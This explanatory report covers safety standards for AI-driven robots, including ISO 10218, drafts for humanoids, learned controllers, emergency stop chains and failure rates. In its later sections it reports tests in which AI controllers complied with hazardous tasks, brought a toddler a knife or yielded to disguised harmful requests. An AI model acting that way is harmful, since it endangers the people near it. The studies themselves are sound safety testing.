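# Robot safety standards for AI-driven robots: human control, safe stopping and accountability

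## How robot safety standards work

Robot safety standards are technical documents that set out how to design, install and use robots so that they do not injure people. Committees of robot makers, installers and safety authorities write most of them under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The main standard for factories is ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, the jointed arms that weld, paint and load machines. ISO published the first part, on the robot itself, in 2006 and the second, on installation, in 2011. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with workers, followed in 2016 (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026). ISO issued new editions of both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025.

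The typical robot arm of those years repeats movements that a person has programmed. It is bolted to the floor, usually behind a fence, and its brakes hold it still when someone cuts the power. Some newer robots are instead moved by a learned controller, which is software that engineers train on data rather than write as rules. Some of these robots also stand on legs or two wheels and need power to stay upright. Most of the rules that now apply to these newer robots predate them.

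### Laws set goals and standards offer a means

A machinery law typically states what a machine must achieve but not how to engineer it. Standards provide that detail. The EU's Machinery Directive, for example, lists "essential requirements" on matters such as emergency stops, power failure and loss of stability. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-1, includes an annex by the European standards body CEN, with a table that matches each legal requirement to the relevant clauses of the standard. The requirement on emergency stops, for instance, is matched to three clauses on controls and stopping.

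CEN describes the standard in that annex as "one voluntary means" of meeting the directive. A manufacturer may ignore it and show by other evidence that the machine is safe. But following the standard gives the machine a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption begins only when the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, lasts only as long as the citation, and applies only within the standard's scope. BSI's table lists the directive's whole chapter on hazards due to the mobility of machinery as "Not covered". The maker of a robot that drives or walks therefore gains no presumption from ISO 10218-1 on those hazards, even if the robot's arms comply with the standard.

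The 2025 edition still has European endorsement. The British edition shows that CEN approved the text without modification in January 2025 and required its members to adopt it. Hartmann and colleagues, however, describe the 2025 edition as an international document without mandatory regional endorsement, unlike the 2011 edition.

Other countries use the same technical content in their own systems. The American standard ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is harmonized with the new ISO 10218, according to Schirn (2025), in *What's New in the ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. China is moving toward mandatory standards for humanoid robots. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua, report that the industry ministry opened a consultation in early December 2026 on plans for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. The ministry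 also sought comments on plans for eight other mandatory standards, including separate ones for the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids. These are proposals to write standards, so nobody has to comply with them yet.

### General, group and product standards

Machinery standards come in three types. Type-A standards give principles for all machines, and the relevant one here is ISO 12100, on risk assessment. Each type-B standard covers one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. ISO 13849-1 covers the reliability of safety-related controls, ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop, and IEC 60204-1 covers electrical equipment. A type-C standard, such as ISO 10218, brings together the general rules for one family of machines.

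When the layers conflict, the most specific one takes precedence. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) contains the usual clause that the provisions of a type-C standard override differing ones in type-A and type-B standards for machines built to it. The committee for a product can therefore relax or tighten a general rule when it knows the machine well. If a machine has no type-C standard, as with balancing robots in factories, the maker has to build the whole safety argument from the general layers.

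### A risk assessment, worked through for one arm

ISO 12100 sets out the method for risk assessment. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 listed six matters that an assessment had to consider, including unexpected start-up and access by personnel. Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 edition replaces this list with a single sentence requiring an assessment in accordance with ISO 12100.

Suppose an arm lifts metal castings from a conveyor into a fixture, while a worker inspects finished parts at a bench a metre away. Every few minutes the worker leans in to straighten a casting. The assessor first defines the machine's limits: what the arm is for, how far it reaches, who comes near it, and what misuse is foreseeable, such as freeing a jammed casting without stopping the arm. The assessor then identifies the hazards. The gripper can crush a hand against the fixture. The arm can strike the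 worker's head or start up while the worker is leaning in, and a casting can slip from the gripper.

For each hazard, the assessor estimates the risk from the severity of the possible injury and its likelihood. Likelihood depends on how often the worker is exposed, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether the worker could get out of the way. A crushed hand may never heal fully, and the worker leans in dozens of times a shift with little time to pull back from a fast arm. That risk is too high to accept, so the assessor has to reduce it by applying measures in a fixed order.

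The first step is to remove the hazard by design. The integrator, the firm that builds the arm into a working installation, can move the bench beyond the arm's reach or widen the gap between gripper and fixture so that it cannot trap a hand. ISO 13854, the standard on crushing gaps, sets the minimum for a hand at 100 millimetres. The advantage of this step is that the arm cannot reach the bench even if the software goes wrong.

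Protective devices address the remaining hazards. A laser scanner near the floor can stop the arm when the worker steps too close, and the longer the arm takes to stop, the larger the detection zone must be. ISO 13855 assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the scanner, controls and brakes together take half a second to stop the arm, the worker covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the zone must begin at least that far from the danger, plus an allowance for the worker's outstretched arm.

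Warnings come last and include signs, floor markings, training and a handbook section on the remaining risks. They rank lowest because they work only if people follow them. The assessor then estimates the risk again, because a safeguard can create a new hazard, such as a fence that traps a technician inside with the robot arm.

Each installation of a robot needs its own risk assessment. In its introduction to Part 2, ISO (2025) explains that it does not list every significant hazard because the range of uses is too broad, and contrasts an arm that handles a small hot bolt with one that handles a large box of paper tissues. Whoever integrates the robot is responsible for the assessment. Many factories buy the equipment and put it together themselves, and Part 2 then applies to them, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

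### Safety functions and their grades

In the example, the scanner, the control unit connected to it and the circuit that halts the motors together perform a safety function, which is a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. The software that decides where to put the next casting performs no safety function, as long as the scanner can stop the arm without it. Much of the practical debate about learned controllers concerns how to keep such software separate from the safety functions.

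The standards grade a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves people without its protection. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. Both scales are based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A function designed and assessed to meet a given probability is called "safety-rated".

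| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure per, running continuously | SIL for the same range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

These failure rates are reassuring for a single robot but less so for a fleet. A thousand robots running day and night, each with one stop function at the weakest end of PL d, would average almost nine dangerous failures a year in total. A failure would injure someone only if a person needed the stop before anyone noticed the fault.

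The required grade depends on the risk. ISO 13849-1 provides a decision tree for choosing it, based on whether the possible injury is slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether the person can avoid the harm. The results range from PL a, for slight, avoidable injuries with rare exposure, to PL e, for serious, barely avoidable injuries with frequent exposure. The arm beside the bench could cause serious injury, and the worker is frequently exposed to it, so it needs PL d if it moves slowly enough for the worker to pull back and PL e otherwise.

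ISO 10218-1 sets in advance the grade that a robot's built-in safety functions must meet. The 2011 edition set PL d or SIL 2 as the general requirement for every robot. The new edition keeps that requirement for Class II robots and accepts PL b or SIL 1 for Class I, a category of small machines. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a Class I robot has a moving arm mass of at most 10 kilograms, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a maximum speed of 250 millimetres per second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II.

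The failure rates cover hardware faults, such as a relay that welds shut or a sensor that stops working. Design and software mistakes have no such rate, so the standards prescribe a disciplined process of written specifications, reviews and tests to guard against them. If a learned controller steers a working arm into a person, no failure of the kind in the table has occurred. This is one reason it is hard to say what a PL for "the AI" would mean.

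### Safe states and the three kinds of stop

Most safety functions end by bringing the machine to a safe state, a condition in which it presents no unacceptable risk. For a bolted-down arm that usually means standstill. IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three ways of getting there, known as stop categories:

- **Category 0:** the control system removes power from the motors at once. Brakes and friction bring the arm to rest, and it may leave its planned path on the way.
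- **Category 1:** the motors brake the arm under control, and the power goes off once it has stopped.
- **Category 2:** the motors brake the arm under control, and the power stays on to hold it in place.

The categories describe how a machine stops, but stops also differ in who or what triggers them. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand to avert danger, as a backup to other protection. A safety function triggers a protective stop automatically, as the scanner does when the worker steps into its zone.

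A category 0 stop does not depend on the motor controls, so it works even when they have failed. A category 1 stop is gentler on the machine and keeps the arm on its path, but it needs working controls for the second or so that braking takes. A category 2 stop lets the arm pause while holding a casting and resume quickly. The motors stay powered, so another safety function has to check that the arm stays still. ISO 10218-1 now includes this function as "monitored-standstill".

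### Which standard covers which robot

The type-C standard that applies to a robot depends on where it works and how it moves, not on how its software was developed. The table shows the standards' status in late 2026. The stages for the robotics committee's own projects come from ISO's project list as of June 2026.

| Robots | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms | ISO 10218-1:2025 | In force |
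| Industrial arms built into an installation | ISO 10218-2:2025 | In force |
| Driverless industrial trucks | ISO 3691-4 | In force, current edition 2023 |
| Personal care robots | ISO 13482:2014 | Revision at final draft in June 2026, possibly published since |
| Balancing industrial robots | ISO/CD 25785-1 | Committee draft |
| Other industrial mobile robots | ISO/WD 26058-1 | Working draft |

ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces where the public is excluded and everyone present is a working adult. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* excludes medical and military robots, consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and any robot that lifts people. It defines an arm on a moving platform as an industrial robot, but does not cover the hazards of the platform's movement.

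ISO 13482 applies to robots in homes, shops and hotels. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as household servant robots and machines that carry or physically support people. Its successor, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers professional and commercial service robots and was in the approval phase in June 2026. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a page by the testing company Intertek, already advertises a webinar on "the updated EN ISO 13482:2026". This suggests the new edition will be published in the second half of the year, but a webinar announcement is weak evidence.

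No standard in force fits a humanoid that carries boxes in a warehouse. *Robotics — Part 1*, a proposal for a new standard that the British standards body BSI put out for comment, lists the gaps: ISO 3691-4 excludes self-balancing machines, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. The proposal also notes that such robots were already working in facilities.

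The project has since become ISO/CD 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to keep their balance, with or without arms, in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes robots whose travel is entirely controlled by a human operator. The latest status found, from June 2026, was stage 30.20, at which the committee was reviewing a first full draft. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by working group member Novanta, dates the start of work to July 2025 and mentions a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. A companion standard on integration, the counterpart of ISO 10218-2, is a separate project for later.

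Two ISO working drafts may eventually make it clearer which standard covers which robots. The draft for industrial mobile robots leaves trucks to ISO 3691-4 and machines that balance to stay upright to ISO 25785-1. The other, ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is planned as a type-B standard with requirements common to industrial and service robots. The United States has moved faster on industrial mobile robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the third part of the US R15.08 series, which covers the duties of companies that use these robots, came out in September.

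Research offers limited help in the meantime. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. Most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards. The review found that key safety standards are not being adapted as fast as the technology is developing.

### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed

The revision made ISO 10218-1 much longer and more exact. Hartmann and colleagues counted 81 defined terms, up from 38 in 2011. The design chapter roughly tripled, to more than 60 provisions. Several new safety functions concern stopping, including one that limits how long the robot takes to stop and another that limits how far it travels while stopping. For robots without those functions, the manufacturer must measure stopping time and distance at 33, 66 and 100 percent of speed, load and reach. The handbook must now give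 the performance figures and response times of each safety function, which an integrator needs for calculations like the one with the scanner.

The cybersecurity requirements are entirely new. The manufacturer must assess whether a network attack could endanger people and, if so, add protections such as user authentication and encrypted communication. There must also be a way to verify the settings of safety functions, such as a speed limit stored in software, so that altered values can be detected. Checksums are one such method.

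The committee also took over most of ISO/TS 15066, the specification for shared workspaces. Most of that material went into Part 2 because, as ISO writes there, collaboration "relates to the application and not to the robot alone". The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" for the same reason, since even a gentle arm is unsafe to work beside if its gripper holds a knife. Part 2 now gives separate limits for quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part, and transient contact, in which it strikes a person who can recoil. These limits are in an informative annex, so they are formally guidance, but the chapter on verification has its own clause on biomechanical limits.

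### AI in the standard, and two assumptions

The two editions of ISO 10218 are fourteen years apart, and machine learning transformed robotics in the second half of that period, but the new edition reflects little of this. None of the seven main changes listed in the foreword to Part 1 is about learned software. The table of contents and introduction don't mention AI, and none of the standards that Part 1 makes binding by reference is about AI. The robotics committee's project list has several dozen titles, and the closest to AI is a working draft on datasets for humanoid robots.

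The standard still covers learned controllers. ISO defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", and an arm run by a neural network fits this definition. Its maker must provide the same stops, limits and performance levels as the maker of any other industrial robot. But the standard has no clause on how to train the controller, how to test it or when to retest it after an update.

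*Robotics standards and the pathway to deployment*, a 2026 post by committee member Jelizaveta Konstantinova for Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, describes ISO/IEC TS 22440, a draft on AI in safety-critical systems of every kind. The draft treats gaps in the training data, and drift between that data and the real world, as faults that engineers have to analyse. It also replaces a fixed statement of performance with a statistical one that has a confidence level. Konstantinova sees this as an extension of ISO 10218-1, which she describes as "grounded in principles of predictable behaviour".

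The system rests on two assumptions, the first of which is that people can specify the robot's behaviour in advance. A risk assessment starts from the tasks, and ISO's definition of a robot application includes a "task program". This assumption matters less when the robot is behind a fence, because the fence and the stop work the same whatever the arm does. It matters a great deal where people share the space, because the assessor beside the inspection bench has to judge which movements could bring the gripper near a hand, and a learned controller can produce movements that nobody listed.

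The other assumption is that stopping makes a robot safe. The committee has long known of exceptions, and the 2025 edition addresses them for robot arms. The arm must hold its position when power fails, the manufacturer must address hazards from gravity and stored energy, and there must be a way to move the arm without drive power, for instance to free someone it has pinned. With these requirements, standstill remains a good safe state for a machine bolted to the floor. The draft standard for balancing robots, however, covers machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power".

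## Why robots run by learned software act unexpectedly

Many of the learned controllers now being tested in factories are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) classes them as a type of "robotic foundation model", which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks and robot bodies with little extra work. Conventional controllers are inflexible because each fits one robot and one job, but engineers can predict what they will do.

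### From camera image to motor command

Suppose the arm that lifts castings into a fixture beside the inspection bench now runs on a VLA, and a worker types "put the casting in the fixture". An encoder divides the camera image into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers that captures shape, texture and position. The software converts the words of the instruction into numbers too. A large network then combines both with the current angles of the arm's joints and computes the next movement:

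movement = *f*(image, instruction, joint angles; *θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the network's parameters, often billions of numbers. The result is typically a short series of target positions for the joints and gripper, which an ordinary motor controller turns into electric current. The arm moves, the camera supplies a new image and the cycle starts again, usually several times a second. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, stress that this is a closed loop, in which each action changes the scene the software uses to compute the next one. A small error can therefore grow over a few cycles.

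Some systems pair a VLA with a second model. In Google DeepMind's version, a reasoning model plans the steps of a task and tracks progress while the VLA carries out each step (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Other developers skip the VLA and let a general-purpose language model write code that moves the robot.

Developers train the network by recording people steering robots through a task, then adjusting the parameters *θ* until the network's output resembles what the operators did. Parada reports that one Gemini model adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. So few examples may well include none of a worker leaning into the arm's path.

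An engineer can find the line of code that determines what a programmed arm does when a part is missing, but a VLA's code has no such line. The code specifies only the arithmetic, which is the same whether the robot folds towels or loads castings, while the robot's behaviour depends on the learned parameters. Engineers can check the network's output for any given image, but they cannot check every possible image. Even for small colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Tests cover a tiny sample of these, and nothing guarantees that the robot will move sensibly in response to the rest.

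### Five causes of unexpected movement

The most familiar cause is a fault. For example, if a sensor in the arm's elbow sticks and keeps giving the same angle, the controller computes each movement from a position the arm has already left, and the gripper swings past the fixture. A programming mistake can have the same effect. Performance levels and the development rules that go with them are meant to make such failures rare.

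An unfamiliar scene can make a robot move unexpectedly even when nothing is faulty. For example, the operators who recorded the training examples might have worn blue gloves. If a new worker in grey gloves reaches in to straighten a grey casting, the network may respond to the glove as it would to the casting and close the gripper on the worker's hand.

A robot can also act on the wrong meaning of an instruction. For example, a worker might see the arm pick up a cracked casting and call "drop it", meaning that the arm should abandon the job. If the controller opens the gripper instead, the casting could fall on the worker's foot.

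In other cases the scene is ordinary and the instruction clear, but the movement is dangerous because of where people are. The arm carries a casting to the fixture by the shortest path at its usual speed. That path suits the task, but today the worker's head is in the way. Self-driving cars have the same problem. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over after a collision, which is normally sensible, but a pedestrian was trapped underneath it.

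The remaining cause is interference by an outsider, who might alter commands on the robot's network or disguise a harmful request as a routine one. The cybersecurity clauses in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 address attacks through the network, but they offer less protection against a harmful instruction that an authorized user sends through the normal channel.

In the cases of the grey glove, the cracked casting and the shortest path, every component works as designed, so a technician who checked the arm afterwards would find nothing to repair. The camera delivers a sharp image, the computer calculates correctly and the motors reach their targets to the millimetre.

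Redundancy, the usual defence against faults, doesn't help either. Designers of safety controls often install two channels and stop the machine if their outputs differ. But if two computers run the same network on the same image and the network is wrong, both will command the same wrong movement and the machine won't stop. A safety function's hardware can therefore meet PL e even if the network gives the wrong output whenever a grey glove appears in the image.

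A risk assessment under ISO 12100 covers such cases only if the assessor thinks of the grey glove beforehand. The laser scanner doesn't depend on the assessor's foresight, but it protects only against the arm itself. If a robot leaves a spray can on a hot stove, no scanner around the robot will detect the danger.

### Safety of the intended functionality

Car makers met this problem earlier, with driver-assistance systems. A camera-based emergency brake may mistake a shadow for an obstacle and brake hard on an empty motorway, although nothing in the car has failed. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics, does not cover such cases, so ISO published a companion standard in 2022, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise without a fault, from gaps in a function's specification, limits in its sensors or algorithms, or foreseeable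 misuse. A separate standard on vehicle cybersecurity covers attacks by outsiders.

ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should change the system or restrict its use to address known hazardous situations, and search for unknown ones through road tests, simulation and analysis of what might trigger a wrong response. The aim is to shrink both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable, then keep monitoring the product after it goes on sale, because new triggers will turn up.

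In the arm example, the grey glove is an unknown hazard until a test with different gloves reveals it. The maker can then add grey gloves to the training data and retest, the integrator can require blue gloves, or the scanner's zone can be enlarged so that the arm stops before a hand comes within reach. Enlarging the zone is the strongest option because it also works for glove colours that nobody tested.

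The ISO 21448 method of searching for unknown hazards works less well for a robot that accepts any instruction. An emergency brake has a single function, and its developers can describe the roads and speeds for which they built it. The developers of a household robot that takes open-ended spoken instructions cannot list all its tasks, so the search for unknown hazards has no obvious boundary. They can set a boundary by restricting the robot's tasks and locations, as a factory does. ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, so robot makers who use it do so voluntarily. The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 would bring a similar analysis to other industries.

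### How often learned robots complete their tasks

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's current VLA on 10 November 2026. The company had tested it in a proof of concept on production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid made by Apptronik picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers, with a 96 percent success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. Without the number of attempts, the figure is hard to interpret. If it meant 48 successes in 50, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about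 87 and 99 percent.

Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists widely varying results for three tasks, though the earlier model had never succeeded at two of them.

General-purpose language models can now also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave several of them control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task and kept only the notes and code it had written. The firm then tested it on ten new scenes per task with different rooms, lighting and layouts, which makes the test a fair measure of how well a skill carries over to an unfamiliar scene.

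| Controller and setting | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, car plants | Sorting metal brackets | 96% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, laboratory | Closing a toolbox lid | 93% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, laboratory | Moving a hanging cup to a table | 75% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, laboratory | Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 52% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, simulated humanoid | Ten household and industrial tasks | 61% |
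| Claude Fable 5.2, simulated humanoid | The same ten tasks | 43% |

The averages for the simulated humanoid combine very different results. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on three tasks, including fitting a part onto a cart at a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

These figures will soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and reports the share of tasks that the best available controller completes at least 80 percent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent in the following three months. But reliability in industry takes more than task success. Kube and colleagues rated 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety and response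 time. A language model did most of the rating, and experts checked it. Even the best robot models met only a fraction of the criteria.

### What a failure rate tells about injury

The 4 percent failure rate doesn't measure how often the robot endangers someone. Most failures are harmless, such as missing the bracket, dropping it or putting it in the wrong slot. An attempt can also count as a success even if the robot hits a worker with its elbow while placing the bracket.

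The success rate does show how much protection other safeguards must provide. If the humanoid handles one bracket a minute, a 96 percent success rate means 2.4 failures an hour. A safety function at the weak end of PL d fails dangerously about once in a million hours. If the controller alone had to protect the worker to that standard, no more than one failed pick in 2.4 million could be dangerous, even assuming that every successful pick is safe. No published trial is nearly large enough to show this, so designers rely on separate safety functions to protect the worker.

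Low skill can also make a robot look safer than it is. A robot that cannot grip a knife will not hurt anyone with it, whatever instruction it receives. As success rates rise, this accidental protection disappears, and the software's ability to recognise danger matters more.

### Whether the models recognise danger

Google DeepMind measures this with a series of tests called ASIMOV. For the 2025 version, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues turned reports of real injuries into realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe, then tested whether models perceived the risk and intervened (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*). ASIMOV-Agentic followed in July 2026 and includes tests of whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and calls for human help when it is uncertain.

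The latest test in the series, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, was released with Gemini Robotics 2.5 and contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of such attempts, compared with 82 percent for the older Gemini Robotics ER 2. 凤凰网 presents these figures as scores on the new test, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) says the company did not identify the 99.5 percent as an ASIMOV-Jailbreak score. Either way, the 99.5 percent is a result for Argon, a general model that helped develop the new VLA, and not for the VLA that moved the humanoid's hands in the car plants.

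Tests by outside groups have produced much worse results. In September 2026 the research group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three AI controllers operated a pair of real robot arms. The researchers repeatedly gave them five hazardous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster or a lithium power bank into a pot of water. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the controllers explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

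A lack of knowledge about the danger does not seem to explain these acts. A follow-up, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), gave models the same requests as text, in simulation and on the real arms, and found that refusals in chat did not carry over to robot control. *SayDo* (2026) also compared chat with control of a simulated robot, using six models and eleven tasks with commonly known hazards, such as mixing bleach with acid, and identified a failure that tests in text alone miss.

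*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, an Anthropic study from December 2026 (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026), suggests that learned software controlling a robot can miss dangers that it handles safely when they are described in writing. The study tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always harmless in the written tests. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand what was around them, and the smaller model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A written scenario mentions the toddler, whereas a robot's software has to identify the child in a camera image and connect the child's presence with the danger of the knife. The team designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30 percent is not an estimate of how often this would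 happen in real homes.

Artificial test scenes also distort the results. In one RoboHarm test, a knife, a loaf and a baby doll were on the table, and the instruction was to "stab the thing that's not the bread please". The target really was a doll, so a model that complied may have judged the scene correctly. The toaster and the power bank are better evidence because those hazards were real. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), which tested twelve models in simulated homes, had the same problem because agents often called a baby a doll and carried on with the task. The researchers then added a sentence to the models' instructions saying that everything in the images was real. The maker of a household robot could do the same, but a model that still mistook a baby for a doll would remain dangerous even if all the robot's sensors worked.

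Robot software can help keep people safe without being a safety function. According to Parada, Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect people nearby and stop the robot if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature in an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". An integrator can use the extra stop but cannot substitute it for the scanner in the risk assessment.

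### Incidents with humanoid robots

Public information about real incidents is thin, and much of it comes from videos and disputed claims. The most serious allegations concern Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in November 2025. According to CNBC, he alleges in the complaint that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, that one cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction, and that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns. The company told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods. "Malfunction" could mean that a part broke or that the learned controller produced the movement with everything in working order.

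In February 2025 a Unitree H1, a Chinese humanoid robot about as tall as an adult, lurched toward spectators at a festival in China, and security staff pulled it back. News outlets reported that the organisers called it a simple robot failure. That does not identify the cause, and the video does not rule out either a fault or an unfamiliar scene, such as a crowd pressing against a barrier.

The cause is clearer for another H1, which thrashed in July 2025 while hanging from a support at REK, an American company that stages robot fights. REK's head, Cix Liv, explained that the team had run a full-body controller while the robot's feet were off the ground. Such a controller keeps a robot balanced by pushing against the floor. Without a floor to push against, its corrections did not affect the robot's balance, and it probably made larger and larger ones. On this account, the team had switched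 on a working controller in a situation it was not built for, and nothing in the robot had broken.

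## How an emergency stop works

When a robot arm does something unexpected, the last resort for people nearby is usually a red button on a yellow background. Pressing it triggers a chain of electrical devices, the last of which cuts power to the motors. On a conventional arm, the software that plans the movements is not part of this chain, whether or not it uses machine learning.

### From the button to the motors

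Siemens, a German maker of factory controls, divides a safety function into three steps: detect, evaluate and react. Suppose the arm beside the inspection bench swings toward the worker, who hits the emergency stop button. In the detection step, the press opens two contacts inside the button, each on its own circuit. A light curtain, a row of infrared beams between two posts, can start the same sequence automatically. When a hand breaks a beam, the curtain switches off its two outputs. This triggers a protective stop rather than an emergency stop, but the evaluation and reaction steps can be identical.

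The evaluation step takes place in a safety controller, an industrial computer that runs a short, fixed program and constantly checks its own hardware. It reads both circuits many times a second and switches off its output if the current disappears from either. A cut cable therefore stops the arm, just as pressing the button does.

The reaction step depends on two contactors, which are heavy switches in the supply line to the motors. An electromagnet holds each one closed. When the controller's output turns off, the electromagnets release and springs force the contactors open, cutting power to the motors. The arm's brakes need current to stay open, so they clamp shut at the same moment. This is a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the contactors open only after the arm has stopped.

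### How often the chain fails

Siemens has published a reference design for such a chain, built around one of its S7-1500 safety controllers. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the design's rates of dangerous failure.

| Step | Parts | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button with two contacts | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
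| Evaluation | Safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Whole chain | | about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

The steps' failure rates add together because a failure in any one step prevents the stop. The total rate is lower than PL e requires, at about one dangerous failure in 15,500 years of continuous running, or one every 15 or 16 years across a thousand arms.

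A single contactor would not be reliable enough, because its contacts can weld together when a large current arcs across them, keeping the switch closed after the magnet releases. The design therefore places two contactors one after the other in the supply line, so that either can cut the power alone. The two contacts in the button provide the same kind of redundancy.

Redundancy loses its value if the first fault goes unnoticed. An arm with one welded contactor still stops normally, and it could run that way for years until the second one welds too. Diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that a system detects by itself, is at least 99 percent for both the button and the contactors in the reference design. The input module compares the button's two contacts and detects a fault when they differ. A simpler Siemens circuit checks before each restart that both button contacts have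 closed again and that both contactors are open, which reveals a welded contactor.

The remaining weakness is common-cause failure, in which one event disables both channels. An overheated cabinet or a voltage surge could weld both contactors, and two from the same faulty batch could fail in the same week. If each contactor welded shut once in 10 million hours, the system tested both every day, and the failures were independent, both would be welded at the same time about once in 4 trillion hours. The reference design's calculation under IEC 62061 assumes that 10 percent of failures affect both channels. On that assumption, both would weld together once in 100 million hours, about 40,000 times as often.

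A third contactor of the same type would therefore add little protection. Designers can reduce risk more by preventing failures that share a cause, for example by separating cables and protecting against surges. ISO 13849-1 assigns points to such measures and requires a total of at least 65.

These failure rates are estimates from component data and agreed formulas. The IEC 62061 calculation gives the same chain a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸, almost 70 percent higher, mainly because its figure for the contactors is five times as large. Both calculations put the reference design in the highest grade. Contactors wear out with use, so the chain's failure rate is higher on an arm that stops every few minutes than on one that stops once a week.

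### How far away a light curtain must be

An automatic stop protects the worker only if the arm comes to rest before the worker can reach it. ISO 13855 gives a formula for the distance between the light curtain and the danger zone:

S = K·T + C

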